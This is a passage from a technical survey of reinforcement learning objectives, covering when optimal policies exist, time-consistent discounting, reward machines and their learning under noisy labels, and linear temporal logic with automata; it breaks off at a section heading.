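1. Take a list of policies whose expected utilities approach the upper limit V*.
2. There are only finitely many ways to behave at step 1, so infinitely many policies on the list share one of them. Of these, infinitely many also behave alike at step 2, whatever they have observed, and so on. Let π be the policy that behaves in the shared way at every step.
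3. For every n, there are policies arbitrarily far down the list that agree with π for n steps. They give the first n steps the same probabilities as π does, so their expected utility differs from that of π by at most the gap at n.
4. As n grows, the gap vanishes, so π achieves V*.

The second step uses compactness, which means that every infinite list of policies contains a sublist that converges to some policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends this to randomised policies using Tychonoff's theorem, and counts a list of policies as converging when the action probabilities converge after each finite history. In the delay task, the list "act at step 1, act at step 2, …" converges to the policy of never acting, but the payoffs approach 1 while that policy is worth 0.

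Without the finiteness assumption, a best policy may not exist even for an agent that acts only once. For example, an agent that can name any positive whole number n and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n has no best choice, because a larger n always gives a larger reward.

If rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, the utility is continuous, however the rewards depend on the past. With rewards between 0 and 1, two histories that agree for n steps can differ in utility by at most the weight of all later steps, dₙ₊₁ + dₙ₊₂ + …, which shrinks to zero as n grows because the weights have a finite sum. For geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, the total weight is 100 and the weight after step 1,000 is about 0.004.

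Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a best policy exists under a somewhat weaker condition, which also allows weights with an infinite sum if the environment is suitable. The expected weighted reward still to come after step t must shrink to zero uniformly as t grows, meaning at a rate that holds for all policies at once. An earlier version, *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), required only that it shrink to zero for each policy separately. The delay task meets that earlier requirement, since there is nothing left to earn after acting, and a policy that never acts earns nothing at any time. But the task has no best policy, so the earlier requirement is too weak to guarantee one.

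### Reaching a goal eventually

Many natural goals aren't continuous. Suppose a history is worth 1 if the agent ever reaches some target and 0 otherwise. For every n, a history that never reaches the target shares its first n steps with one that reaches it later, so two histories can agree for any number of steps and still differ in value by 1.

Continuity is sufficient for a best policy but not necessary. In a finite MDP, some policy maximises the probability of reaching the target. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) notes that this is also true of finite games in which an opponent tries to keep the player from the target, provided the players take turns. With infinitely many states, there may be no best policy. Suppose that acting at step t leads to the target with probability 1 − 1/t and otherwise to a dead end. The state has to include the step number, so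 there are infinitely many states. Waiting another step always improves the chance of success, so no policy is best. Some policies still come as close to the upper limit as one likes. According to *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022), Ornstein showed in 1969 that these near-optimal policies need neither memory nor randomness in such MDPs.

The goal of never entering a forbidden room is as discontinuous, yet a best policy always exists when there are finitely many actions and observations. If the policy π from the proof above enters the room with probability p, nearly all of that probability falls within some finite number of steps. Policies that agree with π for that long enter the room with probability at least close to p. So π can't do worse than the policies that approach it, whereas in the delay task the limiting policy does much worse.

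A designer can make the reaching goal continuous by giving a reward of γᵀ for arrival after T steps, and discounted versions of temporal logic do something similar. But this changes the goal. With γ = 0.99, certain arrival after 100 steps is worth about 0.37, while a 40% chance of arriving at the next step is worth about 0.40. The agent therefore chooses the 40% chance, even though it never arrives in the other 60% of cases.

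### Agents that change their plans

Even if there is a best policy at every step, an agent may keep changing its mind about which one it is. In the model of Lattimore and Hutter, the agent at step k gives the reward at step t the weight dᵏₜ, where k is an index and not a power. The weights are time consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are best by the weights of every step. They prove that this happens exactly when each step k has a positive number αₖ such that

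dᵏₜ = αₖ × d¹ₜ for all t ≥ k.

So the weights may all shrink or grow together as the agent ages, but their ratios have to stay the same. To see why, suppose the agent can have either r points at an earlier date or 1 point at a later one. It prefers the earlier reward if r is greater than the later weight divided by the earlier weight. If r is 0.7 and this ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6 by the time the agent has to choose, the agent first plans to wait but then takes the earlier reward.

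The condition means that the agent uses the same utility function over whole histories at every step. Any fixed history-based goal is therefore time consistent, even if it treats time oddly. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a policy that is best at the start stays best later, except possibly after histories with probability zero. Inconsistency comes from replacing the goal as time passes, as an agent does when it always measures delay from the present.

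If weights depend only on delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent option, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s. Weights that depend on the date allow other consistent options, including a fixed lifetime and the weights 1/t², where t counts from the agent's first step.

Hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to model human impatience, is inconsistent. If a payment d days away has the weight 1/(1 + d), 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.2 and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later the values are 100 and 55, and the person takes the smaller sum. Lattimore and Hutter say that many people show this reversal. Under geometric discounting the comparison is always between 100 and 110γ, so the preference can't reverse.

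A moving horizon can do more damage. Lattimore and Hutter consider a version of the delay task that pays 1/2 for stopping at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. The agent counts only the current step and the next. At step 1 it plans to stop at step 2 for 2/3. At step 2 the 3/4 at step 3 is within its horizon, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, so the agent always has a best plan but never carries it out, and it earns nothing. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead use this kind of horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare in those programs, presumably because few games have rewards that keep improving like this.

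Small inconsistencies are fairly harmless. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by adding up how much the weights change from one step to the next. For example, suppose an agent has rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, and looks only 1,000 steps ahead. It loses at most about 0.004 points out of a possible 99 by changing its plans, judged by its weights at step 1. The bound doesn't guarantee a small loss for the two-step agent because its weights change completely every two steps.

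### Planning against later selves

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights and control over only that step's action. In their example, the weights for steps 1, 2 and 3 are initially 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, the weights for steps 2 and 3 become 3 and 1. At step 1, the agent can take 4 points and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 point and continue. If it continues, it can either take 3 points at step 2, or take 1 point at step 2 and 3 more at step 3.

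| Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | Not available |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it expects a value of 9. At step 2 it prefers the 3 points, so it ends up with a value of 5 by its original weights. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicts that choice and takes the 4 points for a value of 8. It would do better if it could restrict its later choices, like the recovering alcoholic in Lattimore and Hutter who pours the drink away in the morning because it is harder to resist in the evening.

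A policy is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium always exists under the condition they use for best policies, and their proof also relies on compactness, but there may be several equilibria. In the task with the two-step horizon, one equilibrium stops at every odd step and the other at every even step. A player prefers to wait for the higher payment if it expects the next player to stop, but otherwise it stops now, because the step after that is beyond its horizon. The agent earns 1/2 in the odd equilibrium and 2/3 in the even one, and the definition does not select the better one. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent weights.

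These equilibria may depend on the whole history, or at least on the step number. For the more usual policies, which depend only on the current state, Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, report that an equilibrium without randomisation may not exist even with finitely many states, so they let the players randomise. Their method for computing equilibria converges when discounting is strong, but in a two-state example with weak discounting it gets stuck in a cycle of length two.

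### When average and discounted values agree

The limit average describes performance over an endless life, while a discounted value describes the near future. To find when the two agree in the long run, Hutter compares the average reward of the first m steps, as m grows, with the discounted reward from step k onwards, as k grows. He divides the discounted reward by the total remaining discount weight, so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If both limits exist and the discount weights never increase over time, the limits are equal. This holds for every bounded reward sequence, including those from environments that aren't MDPs.

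Either limit can exist without the other:

- For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average tends to 1/2. The geometric value with γ = 0.99 alternates forever between about 0.503 and 0.497.
- For one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average still tends to 1/2, but the geometric value eventually swings between almost 0 and almost 1, because the runs outgrow the horizon. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), whose horizon grows with age, the value does tend to 1/2.
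- For runs that double in length, the average has no limit. Weights of 1/(t ln² t), whose effective horizon grows roughly like t², give a value that tends to 1/2.

Roughly, if the effective horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average has a limit whenever the discounted value does. Power weights such as 1/t² meet both conditions, which is one reason Hutter recommends them.

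Two ways of valuing a policy can agree in the long run but favor different choices at the start. In the version of the delay task that pays 1 − 1/t at every step after the agent acts at step t, the limit average and the discounted value agree in the long run for every policy that acts. There is still no best policy under the limit average, but at step 1 an agent with a discount of 0.99 does best to plan to act at step 10 or 11.

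*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP has a critical discount below 1, above which any policy that is best for the discounted reward is also best for the average reward. But the critical discount depends on the environment. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues point out that it is hard to estimate when the dynamics are unknown, and that most algorithms become unstable as the discount approaches 1.

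### Whether the discount belongs to the goal

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists treat the discount as part of a person's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. The axioms of Koopmans and Pitis support the economists' view, since under both sets of axioms the preferences determine the discount. A discount can also account for the risk of shutdown. If the agent has a 1% chance of shutting down for good after each step, a discount of 0.99 weights each later reward by the probability that the agent is still running to receive it.

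Changing the discount also changes what the agent does. In an example from Naik and colleagues, one action gives 1 point immediately and another gives 2 points after five steps. If both actions lead back to the same choice after the same number of steps, an agent with a discount factor γ below about 0.87 always takes the 1 point, because 2γ⁵ is then less than 1. In the long run, it collects half as many points as it could.

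The argument that the discount is a convenience starts from how people choose it. With bounded rewards and a discount below 1, returns are finite, and each update of a standard planning algorithm brings candidate value functions closer together, so they converge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these as mathematical advantages, and neither reflects what the designer wants. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that there is often no principled way to choose the discount for a given problem. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount should ideally come from the task, but researchers find that lowering it makes training more stable even if the objective has no discount.

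Naik and colleagues go further and argue that in tasks that never end, discounting doesn't define an objective if the agent can't represent every policy, as with a neural network. One representable policy may have the higher discounted value from some states and another from others, so neither is best until someone decides how much each state matters. If each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it, the expected reward is the same at every step, and the discounted value is r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is that expected reward. The discount then only rescales the average reward and doesn't change which policy ranks higher. Weighting by the starting state would keep the discount relevant, but Naik and colleagues think it gives undue importance to the early part of the agent's life.

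This seems right as a criticism of common practice, but it doesn't show that a discounted goal is incoherent. A utility over whole histories is evaluated from the start, and its expected value ranks all policies, including those that can't be represented. The complaint about early life remains, but whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wants. With a discount of 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries 0.004% of the total weight, which someone who runs a data centre for years probably doesn't want.

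Another option is to drop the discount and put any preference about timing into the rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) does this by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, partly because any horizon is too short for some task. This keeps every value finite but doesn't guarantee a best policy, since the delay task stays within that bound and still has none. A guarantee also requires the environment to meet Lattimore and Hutter's uniform condition. A designer who can't ensure this has to use a discount or accept a policy that is only nearly best.

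## Reward machines: finite memory for history-based rewards

A finite MDP with a discount below 1 always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Reward machines bring many history-based goals into this setting. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks the agent's interaction with the environment, summarizes the past in its own state and sets the reward accordingly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent might as well see how it works and use that to learn faster.

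### States, labels and rewards

A reward machine usually works with a simplified description of what happens. The designer chooses a set of propositions, which are facts that can be true or false at each step, and a labelling function L that maps each transition (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions that hold for it. This set is the transition's label. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, then define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

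- U is a finite set of machine states, and the machine starts in u₀.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. It is empty for tasks that never end.
- δᵤ gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the label.
- δᵣ gives the reward. In a simple reward machine, this is a number that depends on the machine state and the label. In the general version, each machine state supplies a whole Markov reward function R(s, a, s′).

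The robot that should serve coffee only on request needs a machine with two states, u₀ when no order is open and u₁ when one is. The propositions are "request" (the robot hears a request in this step) and "cup" (the robot serves in this step).

| Label | From u₀ (no open order) | From u₁ (open order) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stay in u₀, reward 0 | Stay in u₁, reward 0 |
| Request only | Go to u₁, reward 0 | Stay in u₁, reward 0 |
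| Cup only | Stay in u₀, reward −0.2 | Go to u₀, reward 0.8 |
| Both | Go to u₁, reward −0.2 | Stay in u₁, reward −0.2 |

In the last row, the order stays open because of the brewing time. The history "request, wait, silence, serve" takes the machine from u₀ to u₁ and back, with rewards of 0 and 0.8. In "silence, wait, silence, serve", the machine stays in u₀, and the rewards are 0 and −0.2. The last transition is the same in both histories, but its reward differs because the machine is in u₁ in the first and u₀ in the second.

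A general machine with one state can express any Markov reward. A simple machine can do this only if the labels are detailed enough. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that a reward for reaching a particular place requires a label for that place. With more states, a machine can also give different rewards to histories that match different regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition.

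### The product MDP

Pairing each environment state s with a machine state u makes the reward Markov. Action a leads from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. For a simple machine, the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). This reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so it is Markov in the product MDP even if it isn't Markov over the environment states alone. Any policy for the product MDP has the same expected return there as in the original environment with the machine running alongside.

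The product has |S| × |U| states. A common test is the office grid from Toro Icarte and colleagues, which *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes as 12 cells by 9. The agent picks up coffee by walking to a coffee machine and earns 1 point for carrying it to the office. If it steps on a decoration, the episode ends with no reward. The reward machine has two working states, "no coffee yet" and "carrying coffee", and two terminal states for success and failure. The agent therefore has to act in 108 × 2 = 216 pairs of cell and working state. With four possible moves, a table of values has 864 entries, twice as many as a table for position alone.

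### Learning with the machine

The simplest method is to run an ordinary learning algorithm on the product. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)]

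The maximum is over the next action a′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. In a finite product, the estimates converge to the right values if the agent tries every action in every pair infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

This method wastes information, because each step updates the estimate for only one machine state. Counterfactual updates use the same step for all of them:

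1. The agent takes action a in state s, and the environment moves to s′.
2. The labelling function computes the label of this transition.
3. For every machine state ū, the algorithm looks up the reward and next machine state that would have followed if the machine had been in ū.
4. It updates Q(s, ū, a) for every ū.

The agent can start learning the way to the office before it has found the coffee. Suppose all estimates in the office grid start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. When the agent walks into the office without coffee, its estimate for that move with "no coffee yet" stays at 0, but its estimate for the same move while "carrying coffee" rises to 0.5. The next time it enters the neighbouring cell, still without coffee, its estimate for that move while "carrying coffee" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

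These updates are valid because the machine state affects only the reward. The probability of reaching s′ from s is the same whatever the agent has done before, so the invented experiences occur in the right proportions. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these updates still converges to an optimal policy. The argument would fail if carrying a cup made the robot slower and the environment state didn't record whether it was carrying one.

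The machine can also be used for reward shaping, which adds small intermediate rewards when the real reward comes only at the end. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any label, and find the value v(u) of each machine state. In the delivery task with γ = 0.9, "carrying coffee" has a value of 1 and "no coffee yet" a value of 0.9. Setting Φ = −v gives the agent 0.09 for each step without coffee, 0 for picking it up, 0.1 for each further step carrying it and 2 for delivering it.

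Oddly, the shaped reward for stepping on a decoration is 0.9 or 1. This doesn't change which policy is best, because shaping adds the same 0.9 to the return of every history. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step earns 0.9, and one that wanders forever without coffee earns 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Only a delivery raises the return above 0.9. Shaping can still change how quickly an agent learns.

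### Experiments with hand-written machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested a version of counterfactual updates that keeps a separate Q-table for each machine state. In the office grid, the agent had to learn four tasks, such as delivering coffee and visiting four places in order. Over 30 trials, their method learned all four optimally, while Q-learning on the product had not after 50,000 steps. A hierarchical method, which learns a separate skill for each subgoal, settled on worse routes, going to the nearest coffee machine even when a farther one was on a shorter route to the office. The results were similar in a grid modelled on Minecraft, with ten crafting tasks. Their method also did best in a continuous world of moving coloured balls, where neural networks replaced the tables, though its convergence guarantee doesn't hold there.

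The later experiments included a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Each lap earned 1,000 points, minus a small penalty for using large forces. Over 20 runs, agents with counterfactual updates averaged 9 laps by the end of training, and a hierarchical method based on the same reward machine completed about 6. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while the agent with counterfactual updates learned to brake before turning. Without either method, a standard algorithm on the product performed no better than random after 30 million steps.

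Counterfactual updates help less when an agent can't make progress on one stage of a task while attempting another. In a second task, the same robot had to pass a row of markers and reach the last one, which gave the only large reward. It got there in under 90 steps with the hierarchical method, but with counterfactual updates it took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable overall. Shaping helped with Q-learning in the grids but not in the continuous environments. Counterfactual updates also make runs take longer. A single-task run in the office grid took 11.9 seconds with them and 2.5 without, and a run with all ten crafting tasks took 49 minutes instead of 1.3. The extra time is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot, but less so in a fast simulator.

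Researchers have since used reward machines in robotics, planning and teams of agents. Reward machines can also help researchers study neural networks that learn their own memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) adds a perfect machine state to the agent's observation, which makes the problem Markov. It also separates tasks in which the reward itself supports the steps that advance the memory from tasks in which it doesn't. The delivery task is of the second type because picking up the coffee earns nothing, so a network has to learn that this event is worth remembering from a reward that arrives only later.

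### Learning the machine from experience

If nobody writes the machine, the agent can infer one from its traces, which are sequences of labels and rewards. Suppose the agent reaches the office without coffee in one episode and earns 0. In another, it finds the coffee, then reaches the office and earns 1. Two states are enough to reproduce both traces, but one is not, because a one-state machine would have to give rewards of both 0 and 1 for the label "office".

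Many methods search for the smallest machine that fits all the traces so far. The agent starts with a trivial machine and trains with it until the machine predicts a different reward from the one the agent receives. The agent then adds that trace to its examples, finds a new machine and resumes training. Parac and colleagues list several ways to search, including logic solvers, program synthesis and active learning, in which the agent seeks out informative traces.

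The smallest reward machine that fits the traces can leave out part of the task. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Every trace that reaches the office then includes coffee, so the learner outputs a reward machine that gives a reward only for reaching the office. It gives the correct reward for every trace in this building, but in a building with a second door it would reward an agent for arriving without coffee.

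These methods still require someone to supply the labels. Symbolic reward machines remove this requirement by giving their transitions conditions on the raw state, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". Krug and Neider's learning algorithm uses a constraint solver to choose the numbers in these conditions, the rewards and the connections between machine states. It starts with one machine state and adds another whenever no machine of the current size fits the examples. Their main example is an office in which a robot must visit two rooms in order and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The robot moves on a 15 × 11 grid in one version and has real-valued coordinates in another.

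In experiments with discrete and continuous states, Krug and Neider's methods matched existing reward machine methods and outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer still has to choose the form of the conditions, which in these experiments is a box with lower and upper limits for each coordinate. They also prove that the learned machine eventually gives the right rewards if the designer provides suitable conditions and the agent sees every possible sequence of states infinitely often. No real agent does that, so the theorem gives little indication of how much experience is enough.

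Stochastic extensions add randomness to the machine itself. Parac and colleagues mention one by Dohmen and colleagues, in which the next machine state is random, and one by Corazza and colleagues, in which the rewards are random. Learners that require an exact fit have trouble with random rewards. If a good cup earns 0.79 points one day and 0.82 the next, such a learner treats the difference as a sign of a hidden event and may add states to explain it.

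### When the labels are wrong

A mistaken label can put the machine in the wrong state, and the error persists. If a sensor wrongly reports that the robot has picked up coffee, the robot goes to the office and waits for a reward that never comes. When an event is rare, many of even a good sensor's detections are false. In an example from Parac and colleagues, 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. If the robot visited each cell once, the sensor would on average detect coffee correctly 1.98 times and falsely 1.06 times. A detection therefore has only about a 65% chance of being correct.

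Parac and colleagues have the agent keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. After the sensor fires, the agent gives "carrying coffee" a probability of about 65% and "no coffee yet" about 35%. The policy is a neural network that takes the agent's position and these probabilities as input.

To learn the machine, the method samples ten plausible versions of each noisy trace and gives more weight to versions that come up often. A logic-based learner then looks for a simple machine that fits the traces carrying most of the weight, so it can ignore unlikely ones. The learner looks for a new machine when the current one has predicted the outcomes of recent episodes badly. The agent must know for certain whether an episode ended in success or failure, so only the intermediate events can be uncertain.

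They tested the method on three tasks in the office grid and three in the world of coloured balls. In most tests, only the sensor for the task's first required event was noisy. When detections were correct 90% of the time, the method did about as well as an agent with a perfect hand-written machine, although it took longer to learn. At 80%, it did worse on the hardest office task, visiting four places in order. A network with its own learned memory failed at all three office tasks, even without noise. An earlier method for learning reward machines, which treats every label as correct, did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with it.

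In one test with noise in all the relevant sensors, the learned machine even outperformed the hand-written one. At each step, the sensors had a small chance of falsely detecting both coffee and the office, so the hand-written machine's estimated probability of having finished gradually rose until the episode ended too soon. The learned machine took longer to register the task as complete.

When detections were correct 80% of the time, agents did well on tasks with sequences of up to three places, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. Five independent detections are all correct only about a third of the time, so error-free examples become scarce. The method also treats repeated readings as independent. If the agent bumps into a wall beside the coffee machine and stays where it is, its confidence that it has the coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing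 new. Parac and colleagues found that this made little difference in their experiments, but it could matter for a robot that spends a long time in one place.

### Machines from language and images

In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a language model writes the machine from a description in ordinary language. One task is to collect three coloured balls in a fixed order without ever picking up a box. The model first chooses propositions for all the tasks in an environment, then writes a machine for each task. A vision-language model provides the labels by judging which propositions are true in each image. Because these labels can be wrong, the agent again keeps a probability for each machine state.

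The language model wrote ten machines for each of 12 tasks. Of these 120 machines, 114 treated every sequence of labels the same way an expert's machine did, and the other six were malformed. When the experts supplied the propositions, all 120 were correct. These tasks have short, precise descriptions, so the results don't show that a model can work out what a vague instruction omits. A designer can also forget to mention a harmful side effect, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines don't generally solve that problem.

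The agents then learned policies from fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, using reward machines written by experts. Because experts wrote the machines, this part of the study tests the image labels but not the full process of turning a sentence into a policy. The baselines in the table either imitate the recorded behaviour or use the vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole task.

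| Task | Best baseline | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order (grid) | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a cube in a drawer and open a window (robot arm) | 2% | 73% | 72% |
| Close a drawer and a window and lock both (robot arm) | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Pick up a ball, a box and another ball in order (3D rooms) | 44% | 93% | 93% |

The third task shows how much can depend on the labels. Only this task requires the model to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which it does least reliably. In the robot arm tasks, the image shows which parts of the job are complete, so the improvement probably comes from dividing the task into simple questions, not from memory.

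Memory made a clear difference in a separate test on the grid, where the agent had to reach a triangle and then a circle. Parac and Ardon measured how well the vision-language model's progress estimates followed the true order of the images, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.54 when the model estimated progress through the whole task from shuffled images, 0.88 when objects turned yellow after the agent visited them, and 0.99 when each episode was split at the triangle and the model estimated progress through each half separately.

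### Counting and combining tasks

No reward machine can compare counts that have no upper limit. Suppose users make all their requests in the morning, the robot serves in the afternoon, and at closing time it earns a point if it has served exactly as many cups as users requested. For a machine with n states, there are more possible mornings with 0, 1, 2, …, n requests than there are states, so two of them, with i and j requests, leave the machine in the same state. If the robot serves i cups in both afternoons, the machine goes through the same states and gives the same reward at closing time, but the robot should earn the point only on the day with i requests. If there are never more than 100 requests, a suitable machine exists, but it needs at least 101 states to tell the possible mornings apart.

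Toro Icarte and colleagues say that going further requires an external memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machine. The coffee task needs only one counter, which goes up with each request and down with each cup. The robot earns the point if the counter is zero at closing time. The product MDP then needs a copy of each environment state for every value of the counter. Unless something limits the count, the product is infinite, and the guarantees for finite tables no longer apply.

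Zhou and Li's design, which shares the name "symbolic reward machine", lets the machine's conditions and rewards depend on the entire history. Krug and Neider object that reward functions this powerful make the machine unnecessary in theory. The design can express counting, but it gives up the small, explicit memory that makes reward machines useful for learning.

Even finite machines can become too large when a task combines several others. One task in the world of coloured balls is to touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow. The agent can work on the three pairs in any order. Each pair has three stages (not started, half done and done), so the machine needs 3³ = 27 states, including the one for success. Ten such pairs would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. On a 12 × 9 grid, the product would have about 6.4 million states, and each step of experience would trigger tens of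 thousands of counterfactual updates.

Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest updating only a random selection of machine states at each step, which saves computation but doesn't make the machine smaller. Krug and Neider describe Ardon and colleagues' first-order reward machines, which often need fewer states because their conditions can refer to whole sets of objects. But some tasks need a large memory however the designer writes them. An agent with ten unrelated errands has to know which ones it has finished, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, each of which leaves a different set of errands to do.

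## Temporal logic: goals as conditions on infinite sequences

With a reward machine, the designer has to choose the reward given at each step. In temporal logic, the designer instead writes a condition that the whole history must meet, such as "visit both rooms and never enter the laboratory". The value of a policy is the probability that it produces a history that meets the condition. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a more natural way to state requirements, and that the formula gives an independent standard for checking the finished policy. But most learning algorithms maximise rewards, so developers usually have to translate the formula into rewards, and some translations make the wrong policy optimal.

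### Three formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite sequences of labels, where a label is the set of propositions that are true at one step. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
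- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later step.

Only "next" and "until" (U) are basic temporal operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step.

For a walking robot, "G upright" means that it never falls, and "F goal" means that it reaches the goal at some point. "F G upright" means that from some step onwards it stays upright forever, although it may fall any finite number of times before then. Reversing the operators gives "G F upright", which only requires the robot to be upright infinitely often. A robot that keeps falling and getting up again forever satisfies "G F upright" but not "F G upright".

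The coffee robot's task could be G(request → X F cup), meaning that a cup follows every request. This formula contains no numbers and omits some of what the rewards expressed. A robot would satisfy it by serving a cup at every step, or by taking a year to serve each request. The designer can add a condition against unwanted cups, but LTL cannot express that one wasted cup is a fifth as bad as a missed order.

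### What a finite history can settle

Conditions on infinite histories differ in whether anyone can ever establish that they are true or false.

| Type of condition | Example | What a finite history can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | Stay upright for the first 100 steps | The answer is known by step 100 |
| Safety | G upright | A fall refutes it, but nothing confirms it |
| Guarantee | F goal | Arrival confirms it, but nothing refutes it |
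| Neither safety nor guarantee | F G upright | Nothing confirms or refutes it |

After any finite history, the robot might never fall again, which would satisfy "F G upright", or it might keep falling forever, which would violate it. No log of its behaviour, however long, can therefore prove success or failure.

Suppose a history has utility 1 if it satisfies the condition and 0 otherwise. This utility is continuous exactly when the condition is finitary, because continuity requires two histories that agree for long enough to have the same utility. Conditions of the other types give discontinuous utilities. This discontinuity causes most of the difficulty in translating them into discounted rewards, and it also affects what an agent can learn from limited experience.

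### Turning a formula into an automaton

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Let p be true at a step when the car drives into the station. The formula is

(¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p).

It combines a guarantee (at least one visit) with a safety condition (no second visit). One can build an automaton for it by working out, after each label, what the rest of the history still has to satisfy:

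| Automaton state | What the rest must satisfy | Next state if p is false | Next state if p is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (no visit yet) | The whole formula | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₁ (one visit) | G ¬p | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₂ (more than one) | Impossible | q₂ | q₂ |

An infinite history has no last step, so acceptance depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often rather than on where it stops. This automaton accepts a history if it visits q₁ infinitely often, which happens only if the car visits the station exactly once. If the car never goes there, the automaton stays in q₀ forever and rejects the history, although the car could still have succeeded after any finite number of steps.

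Under the Büchi condition, an automaton accepts a history if it visits marked states infinitely often. No deterministic automaton with this condition accepts exactly the histories that satisfy "F G upright". If one did, there would be a history in which the robot stays upright until the automaton reaches a marked state, falls once, stays upright until the automaton reaches a marked state again, and so on. Each wait ends because, if the robot never fell again, the history would satisfy the formula and the automaton would have to keep visiting marked states. The automaton therefore visits marked states infinitely often and accepts this history, even though the robot falls infinitely many times.

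A Rabin automaton solves this with pairs of sets of states (A, R). It accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits some state in A infinitely often and every state in R only finitely often. For "F G upright", it needs only the two states "up" and "down", with A = {up} and R = {down}.

Another solution is to let the agent decide when to commit to one way of satisfying the formula. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) uses automata with jumps that read no label, and makes each jump an extra action for the agent. In the paper's example, F red ∨ F G green, the agent can jump to a part of the automaton that waits for red, or to a part that accepts only if the agent stays in green areas from then on.

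Deterministic Rabin automata recognise exactly the omega-regular objectives. These include everything LTL can express and some conditions it can't, such as "p is true at every second step", with no restriction on the steps in between. An automaton can check this condition by alternating between two states and rejecting if p is false at a step where it must be true.

### The product and its end components

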